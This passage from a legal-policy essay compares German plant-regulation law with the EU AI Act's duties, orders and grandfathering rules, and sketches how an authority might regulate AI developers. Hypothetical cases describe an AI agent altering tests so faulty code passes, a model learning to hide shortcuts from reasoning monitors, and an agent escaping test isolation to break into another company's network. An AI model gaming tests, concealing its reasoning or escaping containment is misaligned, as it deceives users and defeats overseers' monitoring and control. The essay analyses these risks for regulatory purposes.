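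Paul and Nandy describe a second gap, between the continuous duty in Article 9 and the rule on when a provider must repeat the conformity assessment. In their example, a company assesses a chatbot that advises on creditworthiness. Three weeks later, it rebuilds the collection of documents from which the chatbot draws its answers, and the rate of invented information rises from 4% to 9%. They argue that this triggers no new assessment because the model itself has not changed. Their reading is questionable because the Act defines a *substantial modification* as a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. The definition is not limited to changes in the model, and the higher error rate might well affect compliance with the accuracy requirement. But if the original assessment planned for document updates, the company could argue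 that the change was foreseen.

Their proposed remedy is software with 43 automatic checks, which among other things repeats safety tests when the documents change. In a trial on two company systems, it found everything a manual audit had found and cut the audit work by about 75%. The trial was small, but it suggests that companies can automate much of the continuous checking. The company still sets and justifies the pass mark for each test, whereas in Augsburg the TA Luft set the requirement.

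The Code of Practice gives the most concrete timetable for general-purpose models with systemic risk. A signatory writes a *safety framework*, which sets out how it assesses and limits systemic risks, and a *model report* on each such model. It must review the framework at least every twelve months, and sooner if there is reason to doubt that the framework is adequate. For its most capable models, it must update the report at least every six months, unless, for instance, the model has not changed since the last update. It must also update a report when its reasons for considering the risks acceptable no longer hold. Better evaluation methods can make this necessary even if the model has not changed. These commitments come close to a dynamic duty, although only signatories have accepted them.

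These duties normally stay with the original developer. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, companies that modify or fine-tune someone else's model become its provider only in exceptional cases.

### Powers to order changes

Under Article 79, a national authority evaluates an AI system if it has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. If the system breaches the Act, the authority requires the company to take corrective action, which can include withdrawal or recall. The company has at most fifteen working days to comply, whereas the district office in Augsburg gave the biogas operator almost two years. According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 79*, the authority provisionally restricts or prohibits the system if the company does too little.

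Article 82 requires the authority to demand measures against a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk. The German duty of protection works similarly. But Article 82 does not let the authority demand a better safeguard merely because one has become available. The article will have little use before December 2027, when the first high-risk rules apply. Until then, Article 79 mainly serves to enforce the Act's prohibitions and transparency rules.

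The AI Office supervises some AI systems itself. The original Act gave it powers over systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, as with many well-known chatbots. The Omnibus made the AI Office solely responsible for most of these systems. It also put the AI Office in charge of systems whose model comes from another company in the same group, and of AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. The AI Office can order the measures needed for compliance within a reasonable period and impose daily penalties for delay.

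A provider can also offer commitments, which the AI Office may make binding instead of issuing an order. This resembles the plan that a German operator can submit under § 17, except that the operator's plan must achieve more than the authority's orders would. The AI Office can reopen a case closed through commitments if the facts change materially. A newly discovered risk might count as such a change, although the Omnibus does not specify this.

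For the models themselves, the main power is in the European Commission's *Article 93*. "Where necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request a provider to:

- comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and representatives in the EU;
- reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about it;
- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

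If a provider ignores such a request, Article 101 allows the Commission to fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The first item omits Article 55, which contains the duties on systemic risk. Before the Commission can require better safeguards under the second, it must evaluate the model under Article 92. The AI Office may do this after consulting the board of national representatives, particularly if the Act's scientific panel has issued a warning. The Commission can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. The evaluation gives the Commission better evidence than a provider's own report would, but requiring it means that, unlike in Germany, a newly published standard is not enough to start the process.

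It is not clear whether the Commission has used Article 93. The power is only four months old, and the article does not require the Commission to publish its requests. The AI Office, however, must publish its decisions on systems under the Omnibus.

Article 93 also lacks a list of factors like the one in § 17, which includes a plant's remaining useful life. The Commission must respect proportionality as a general principle of EU law, but providers have less guidance on how it will weigh their costs.

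### Systems and models already on the market

§ 5 of the German Act covers old plants even if nobody alters them, whereas under Article 111 the AI Act applies to a high-risk system from before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly after that date. Read literally, Article 111 exempts unaltered older systems from the powers in Articles 79 and 82 as well as from the technical requirements, though other product and data protection law still applies.

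The exemption also covers copies sold later. According to the Omnibus, a provider that has lawfully placed one unit on the market before the deadline may keep supplying units of the same type and model as long as the design stays the same. A company that first sells a hiring program in November 2027 could therefore still sell it unchanged to new private customers in 2035 without meeting Articles 8 to 15.

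The postponement also enlarged the group of exempt systems. The cut-off was originally 2 August 2026, but it now follows the new dates on which the rules start to apply. Providers of hiring or credit software therefore gained sixteen months to release exempt systems, and makers of AI for regulated products gained two years.

Defenders of such an exemption usually argue that developers could not have designed for rules that did not yet apply. This is persuasive for a system from 2020, but much less so for one released in 2027, three years after the Act became law. The exemption also discourages improvement, because a provider who redesigns an old system to make it safer may bring it under the full Act. Software changes far more often than a chemical plant, so many systems may lose the exemption within a few years. Whether a system loses it depends on which changes count as significant. The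 Act's original recitals equate a significant change with a substantial modification, so the dispute over the chatbot's documents arises here too.

There are several exceptions:

- Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if nobody has changed them.
- AI components of certain large EU databases that enter service before 2 August 2027 have until 31 December 2030, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 111*.
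- Generators of synthetic text, images, audio or video from before 2 August 2026 had to start marking their output by 2 December 2026.
- The prohibitions in Article 5 apply whatever the system's age.

Providers who placed a general-purpose model on the market before 2 August 2025 also have a fixed deadline and must comply by 2 August 2027, as the online guide *Article 111* explains. This is much like Germany's TA Luft, which gave old plants five years to meet its requirements.

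### The German and EU rules compared

| | German Act | AI Act: high-risk systems | AI Act: general-purpose models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Standard** | Stand der Technik for precaution, plus a separate duty of protection | "Generally acknowledged" state of the art | State of the art for evaluations; no express level for safeguards |
| **Trigger for new demands** | Any unmet duty, including one that has become stricter | A breach, or a risk despite compliance | A breach, or serious concern after an evaluation |
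| **Power to order** | Subsequent order under § 17 | Correction, withdrawal or recall under Articles 79 and 82; orders by the AI Office for some systems | Requests under Article 93, which the Commission can back with fines |
| **Limit on the power** | Proportionality, with factors listed in § 17 | General principle of proportionality | "Necessary and appropriate", plus proportionality |
| **Older products** | Duties apply; an order or ordinance sets the deadline | Mostly exempt until the design changes significantly | Must comply by 2 August 2027 |

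## Applying the German rules to an AI developer

Nobody seems to have proposed §§ 5 and 17 of the German Act as a template for AI regulation. But German lawyers have drawn on environmental law more generally for AI, and German IT security law already uses the Stand der Technik.

### What lawyers have borrowed so far

In *Recht im Sog der digitalen Transformation*, Hoffmann-Riem (2022), a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, thinks it worthwhile to look for models in other areas of law that deal with risk. Hoffmann-Riem reports that the legal scholar Mario Martini compares the regulation of algorithms with environmental law and with the law on medicines, nanotechnology, human genetics and algorithmic trading. Martini's control system for algorithmic decisions, which the German consumer federation vzbv (2019) published, includes checks before use in sensitive fields and *Betreiberpflichten*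 (operators' duties), a term German lawyers also use for the duties of plant operators. The main duty is to produce lawful and, in particular, non-discriminatory decisions.

Eifert writes in *Staatliche Verantwortung für KI-Infrastrukturen und Datensicherheit* that most proposals to control the risks of AI start with the operator, as the rules for hazardous plants do. IT security law already follows this pattern. Operators of critical infrastructure must keep to the Stand der Technik, and industry associations work out the details with the Federal Office for Information Security. The concept can therefore work for software, at least where the aim is as clear as keeping a power grid running.

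Eifert also warns against assuming that a tool borrowed from another field of law will work. In environmental law, trade associations and standards bodies write detailed standards, often successfully. Data protection law also encourages industries to write their own rules, but Germany produced only two recognised codes of conduct in more than twenty years. Eifert expected AI companies to do no better by themselves, because many are newcomers, the field is international and people in it value disruption over institutions. The EU has since produced detailed rules in its Code of Practice for general-purpose models, but the AI Office had to organise the drafting.

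### A hypothetical order

Suppose a country copies §§ 5 and 17 and applies them to anyone who runs an advanced AI model. A developer there sells an agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself. The agent often cheats. For instance, when a customer asks it to repair a program, it may alter the test so that the faulty program passes.

In this invented case, a laboratory has put the leading agents through the same few dozen scenarios. The agents of three competitors cheat in fewer than 10% of runs, and the fictional agent cheats in about half. The authority drafts an order with three requirements:

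- Within 60 days, the developer must install monitoring software that other developers already use successfully. It watches what the agent does and stops attempts to tamper with tests.
- The developer's next model may cheat in at most 10% of runs, as measured by an approved testing body.
- The developer must send its monitoring results to the authority continuously.

The last requirement has a German precedent. Eifert notes that an authority can order a plant to transmit its emission measurements electronically and continuously.

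The authority must first name the duty it is enforcing. The German Act protects the public and the neighbours, whereas a customer who suffers a loss from faulty work can rely on a contract. The authority would have to show that the agent endangers outsiders to invoke the duty of protection. The duty of precaution is easier to invoke because it requires no such proof. The authority could argue that an agent that gets around tests may also get around security barriers. However, it only "may" act to enforce precaution, whereas it "should" act under the duty of protection.

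Cheating is also a convenient example, because hardly anyone wants it. Eifert points out that lawmakers know fairly well what health is, but that society has yet to decide what it wants to protect in many uses of AI. For example, people accept that supermarkets put cheap goods on the bottom shelf, but nobody has settled how much further an AI system may go in steering customers. An authority could hardly set a limit for manipulation until that is settled.

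The next step is to establish the Stand der Technik (state of the art). Three competitors score below 10%, so the limit looks attainable. But a low score doesn't show whether it came from a training method, monitoring software or the model's general ability, or whether another company could achieve it the same way. A safeguard that works on one model may fail on another, even within the same company.

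The authority would therefore need evidence about the measure itself. Monitoring software is easier to test because testers can run the same agent with and without it, then do the same with agents from other developers. The effect of a training method is harder to isolate, and repeating the training may cost a lot. For the next model, the authority could defend a limit on results, much as the TA Luft limits emissions without always prescribing the equipment. It would still have to show that the developer has a practical way to meet the limit. It would also need to test more than a few dozen scenarios, since an agent that cheats in half of them may cheat more or less often in everyday work.

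The German proportionality factors carry over fairly well. The number of tasks the agent performs corresponds to the quantity of emissions, and its access to bank accounts or company networks affects the danger. The model's remaining life also matters, because retraining a model that the developer will withdraw in three months would be like fitting a new filter to a kiln that is about to close.

Developers replace models often, so they could make this argument every time. German law avoids the problem by requiring a new or substantially altered plant to meet the current standard from the start. The hypothetical order likewise requires only the monitoring software for the old model and applies the 10% limit to its successor. Short product lives make the transfer easier, because an AI developer will probably release a new model within a year, whereas the biogas operator in Augsburg might have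 kept its manual flare for decades.

The 60-day deadline for the software falls between the short deadline in Article 79 of the AI Act and the long one in Augsburg. The software requires no construction work, but the developer needs time for testing because a badly adjusted monitor could also block legitimate work.

If the developer sues, the authority is in a weaker position than the district office was in Augsburg, where the court could rely on the TA Luft. Without an equivalent for AI, a court would have to hear experts from both sides and decide for itself whether the monitoring software is Stand der Technik. Some of the best evidence would be competitors' trade secrets. For such material, Hoffmann-Riem proposes *in-camera* proceedings, in which companies disclose their algorithms or training rules to the court while the other parties see little or nothing of them. Independent experts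 could then advise the judges. This protects the competitor, but the developer would have to contest a standard without seeing all the evidence for it.

Lawsuits could also delay enforcement, because in Germany a lawsuit normally suspends an administrative order unless the authority orders immediate enforcement. The Augsburg case took sixteen months, and an AI developer might withdraw a model sooner than that. An AI authority would probably have to order immediate enforcement often, and the courts would then decide the important questions in summary proceedings.

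The last step under the German rules is to revoke the licence if an order would be disproportionate. The developer has no licence to revoke, so the authority would need a separate power to prohibit operation.

### Plants that need no licence

The lack of a licence is less of an obstacle than it seems, because the German Act also covers plants that are too small or harmless to need a licence under it, such as many workshops. Under § 22, their operators must prevent harmful environmental effects that are avoidable under the Stand der Technik and minimise those that are not. The authority can issue orders under § 24 to enforce these duties. If the operator ignores an order, the authority can prohibit operation under § 25, and it should do so if the plant endangers life, health or valuable property and no other protection is sufficient.

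A German guide to retrofit demands, *Bestandsschutz gegen öffentlich-rechtliche Nachrüstforderungen der Aufsichtsbehörden bei Genehmigung*, cites rulings that the duties in § 22 last as long as the plant operates. A building permit does not prevent an order, even when the permit can no longer be challenged. But if the building authority has already applied these rules and set conditions to protect the neighbours, the owner may rely on those conditions.

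Dynamic duties can therefore exist without a licence, but § 22 is a weaker model than § 5 because it deals with harmful effects and contains no general duty of precaution. In the hypothetical case, the authority would have to show that the cheating agent harms or endangers outsiders, and it would often fail. To strengthen safeguards before harm occurs, a legislature would have to copy the precautionary duty in § 5 and apply it to developers without a licence.

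Without a licensing procedure, an AI authority would also need another way to get the information that licensing provides. An operator who applies for a plant licence describes the plant in detail, so the authority knows what it has approved and what the plant lacks. The AI authority would need at least a register of models and a right to see their technical documents.

### When an order makes things worse

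An AI model may respond to a safeguard by learning to hide the problem the safeguard was meant to fix. A chimney filter can't do this, and its effect can be measured. Suppose the authority orders the developer to penalise its model in training whenever the model's written reasoning, the text in which it works through a task, mentions a shortcut. The model might learn to take fewer shortcuts, or it might only learn not to mention them.

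An authority that counted only the openly discussed shortcuts would report success in both cases. A regulator would do better to measure what agents do and leave the training method to the developer. German law has a similar concern. The Stand der Technik aims to protect the environment as a whole, so a process that cleans the air by poisoning a river would not qualify. But limits on results only help if the tests detect concealed cheating, which is a strong reason to order monitoring and outside testing before ordering any particular kind of training.

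Speed is a harder problem. In the case of the Augsburg flare, five years passed between the standard and the deadline for meeting it. Lawmakers can pass experimental laws as a trial and revise them once researchers have studied the results, but Eifert finds even these usually too slow for AI products and services. Eifert instead favours supervision that runs alongside the technology, as in regulatory sandboxes, where companies test a new product for a limited time while the authority watches closely. But companies apply to join a sandbox. To bind an unwilling developer with an order under § 17, the authority still needs a standard.

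The usual reply is that authorities can require more than a written standard does. BAFU's *Rechtsgutachten Stand der Technik*, a legal opinion for the Swiss environment office, compares the law of Switzerland, the EU, Germany and Austria. In all four, technical norms often set a minimum for as long as they apply, and the authorities only have to find out what has developed since the norms were written. An AI authority could likewise publish a basic standard every year and go beyond it in individual orders.

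Individual orders that go beyond the written text would be faster, but the authority would lose much of the advantage it had in Augsburg. The more an order goes beyond the text, the more the officials must prove on their own, and they would need engineers who can argue with those of the leading companies. Frequent revisions of a short standard seem more realistic than many individual orders.

### Who can receive an order, and who writes the standard

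A developer that runs a model on its own servers for customers to use over the internet resembles the operator of a plant, and can install monitoring for all customers at once. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the numerical parameters, and anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy and remove the safeguards. The authority could issue orders to large hosting companies, but not to thousands of users it doesn't know about.

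Eifert saw a related problem with companies that build other people's AI into their own products without knowing how it works. The proposed remedy also borrows from product law, by requiring developers to watch for new risks after a release, and from chemicals law, which requires companies to pass information along the supply chain. For open weights, this could lead to warnings and safer later versions, but it could not bring back the copies already released. The objection is therefore largely right, and precaution for such models has to come before publication.

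A standard based on the most advanced companies also gives those companies influence over their rivals. Hoffmann-Riem writes that IT standards often begin as the practice of an especially influential or innovative firm, which other firms then adopt. Such a standard may serve the interests of the firm that created it. In the hypothetical case, a leading developer might persuade the authority to require monitoring software that only very large companies can afford, or that the developer itself sells.

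Dynamic standards can also discourage progress. German environmental lawyers have long spoken of a "cartel of silence" among chief engineers, who keep quiet about improvements so that the authorities don't make them compulsory. An AI developer might avoid testing a better safeguard for the same reason.

The German safeguards against both problems are public drafting, broad consultation and the rule that costs must be reasonable for a type of plant. Hoffmann-Riem recommends that the state help write standards, or at least check that they balance the interests involved. For AI, a limit on results would let smaller companies find a cheaper method, but large companies would still have influence because they have most of the data on what works.

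### Operation or sale

The duties in § 5 apply whether or not a plant's operator sells anything, so a faithful copy of the rule for AI would cover models that a developer runs only for its own staff or in its own tests. The AI Act mainly regulates products that companies place on the market or put into service, and it generally exempts research, testing and development before that point.

The difference would matter if something went wrong before release. For example, the fictional developer might test a new agent's hacking skills on a simulated network, and the agent might find a gap in the isolation and break into another company's computers.

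This agent can cause damage before anyone buys it. The other company is like a neighbour whose property is damaged by a plant, regardless of whether the plant's products are on sale yet. Under a copy of § 5, the developer would have to contain the agent during the test. After the break-in, the authority could rely on protection as well as precaution, so it should order better isolation unless the case was unusual.

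Tying duties to operation, as the German rules do, has a geographical drawback. The German authority can visit a steelworks, but an AI developer can run its evaluations in another country and sell the finished model in Germany. A duty tied to operation works best where the leading developers have their computers and staff, above all in the United States. A duty tied to sale gives the EU some power over foreign developers, which is a good reason for the AI Act's approach. A law that used both triggers would cover more cases, but a European authority would still struggle to inspect an internal test in California.

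### Three other proposals

Regulators can use incentives as well as orders to make companies take precautions. Hoffmann-Riem considers commands and prohibitions indispensable for averting some dangers, but generally prefers incentives where regulation depends on creativity and cooperation. Schmidt and Vöneky (2021), in *Neue Wege zur adaptiven Regulierung von Hochrisiko-KI-Technologien*, propose a financial incentive modelled on the regulation of risk in banking. A company that had developed a high-risk AI product would pay a deposit into a fund as a guarantee before selling it. Independent experts would assess the risk, and the deposit would have to be proportionate so that it did not stifle innovation. It would supplement approval procedures and liability, and regulators would collect data on the product's effects.

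The fictional developer would presumably have to deposit more than a competitor whose agents rarely cheat. The authority would not have to find out which safeguard worked best, and the developer could choose the cheapest way to reduce its risk. But the experts would have to estimate the cost of dangers that may never have occurred before. Schmidt and Vöneky discuss whether companies would have the money and whether enough independent experts exist. The deposit is due only just before market entry, so it would come too late for an accident during internal testing, unless the law required it before large tests.

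In the slides *Rechtliche Aspekte der KI als industrielle „Zukunftstechnik“* (Johannes Kepler Universität Linz, 2024), Bergthaler approaches AI from the law on industrial plants and puts more weight on stability. Bergthaler treats emerging techniques as legally unstable and wants them to settle into a Stand der Technik that remains valid for seven to ten years. That period is sensible for a factory that has to recover the cost of its equipment, but for the most capable AI models it would preserve safeguards designed for systems several generations old.

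The slides also call for open-ended framework permits instead of time-limited trials. An operator could then develop its technology within agreed limits without reapplying for each change. This part suits AI better. An authority could let a developer update its agent freely as long as the agent stayed below a set rate of cheating and had no access to certain systems.

*Navigating the sociotechnical labyrinth* (Bakirtzis, Aler Tubella and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar idea called dynamic certification. A drone might first receive permission to fly in rural areas by day, and later over towns or at night if it proves safe. The regulator could withdraw permissions if performance declined or new risks appeared. Under this scheme, a system's permissions depend mainly on evidence about that system. The German duty of precaution, by contrast, can become stricter because other operators have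 found a better method, even if the plant has run without an accident. A framework permit would need a clause with the same effect to keep up with progress elsewhere.

The most far-reaching of the three proposals comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines legislation for the leading developers that includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. The government could block risky training, and developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

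The power to block training resembles the German licensing decision more than a subsequent order, since the government would act before the dangerous system existed. It could prevent harm that no later safeguard would undo, including harm from the release of dangerous open weights. But officials would have to predict what a model will be able to do, while an authority acting under § 17 can examine a plant that is already running. The proposal also does less about the fictional developer, whose agent has outdated safeguards but may not be especially powerful.

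David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). The suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic is among the companies that could most easily afford assessments and resident evaluators. But the waiting period and the power to block training would mainly affect Anthropic and its closest rivals. A copy of § 17 would be at least as open to the same charge, because it would turn the leading companies' methods into duties for everyone else.
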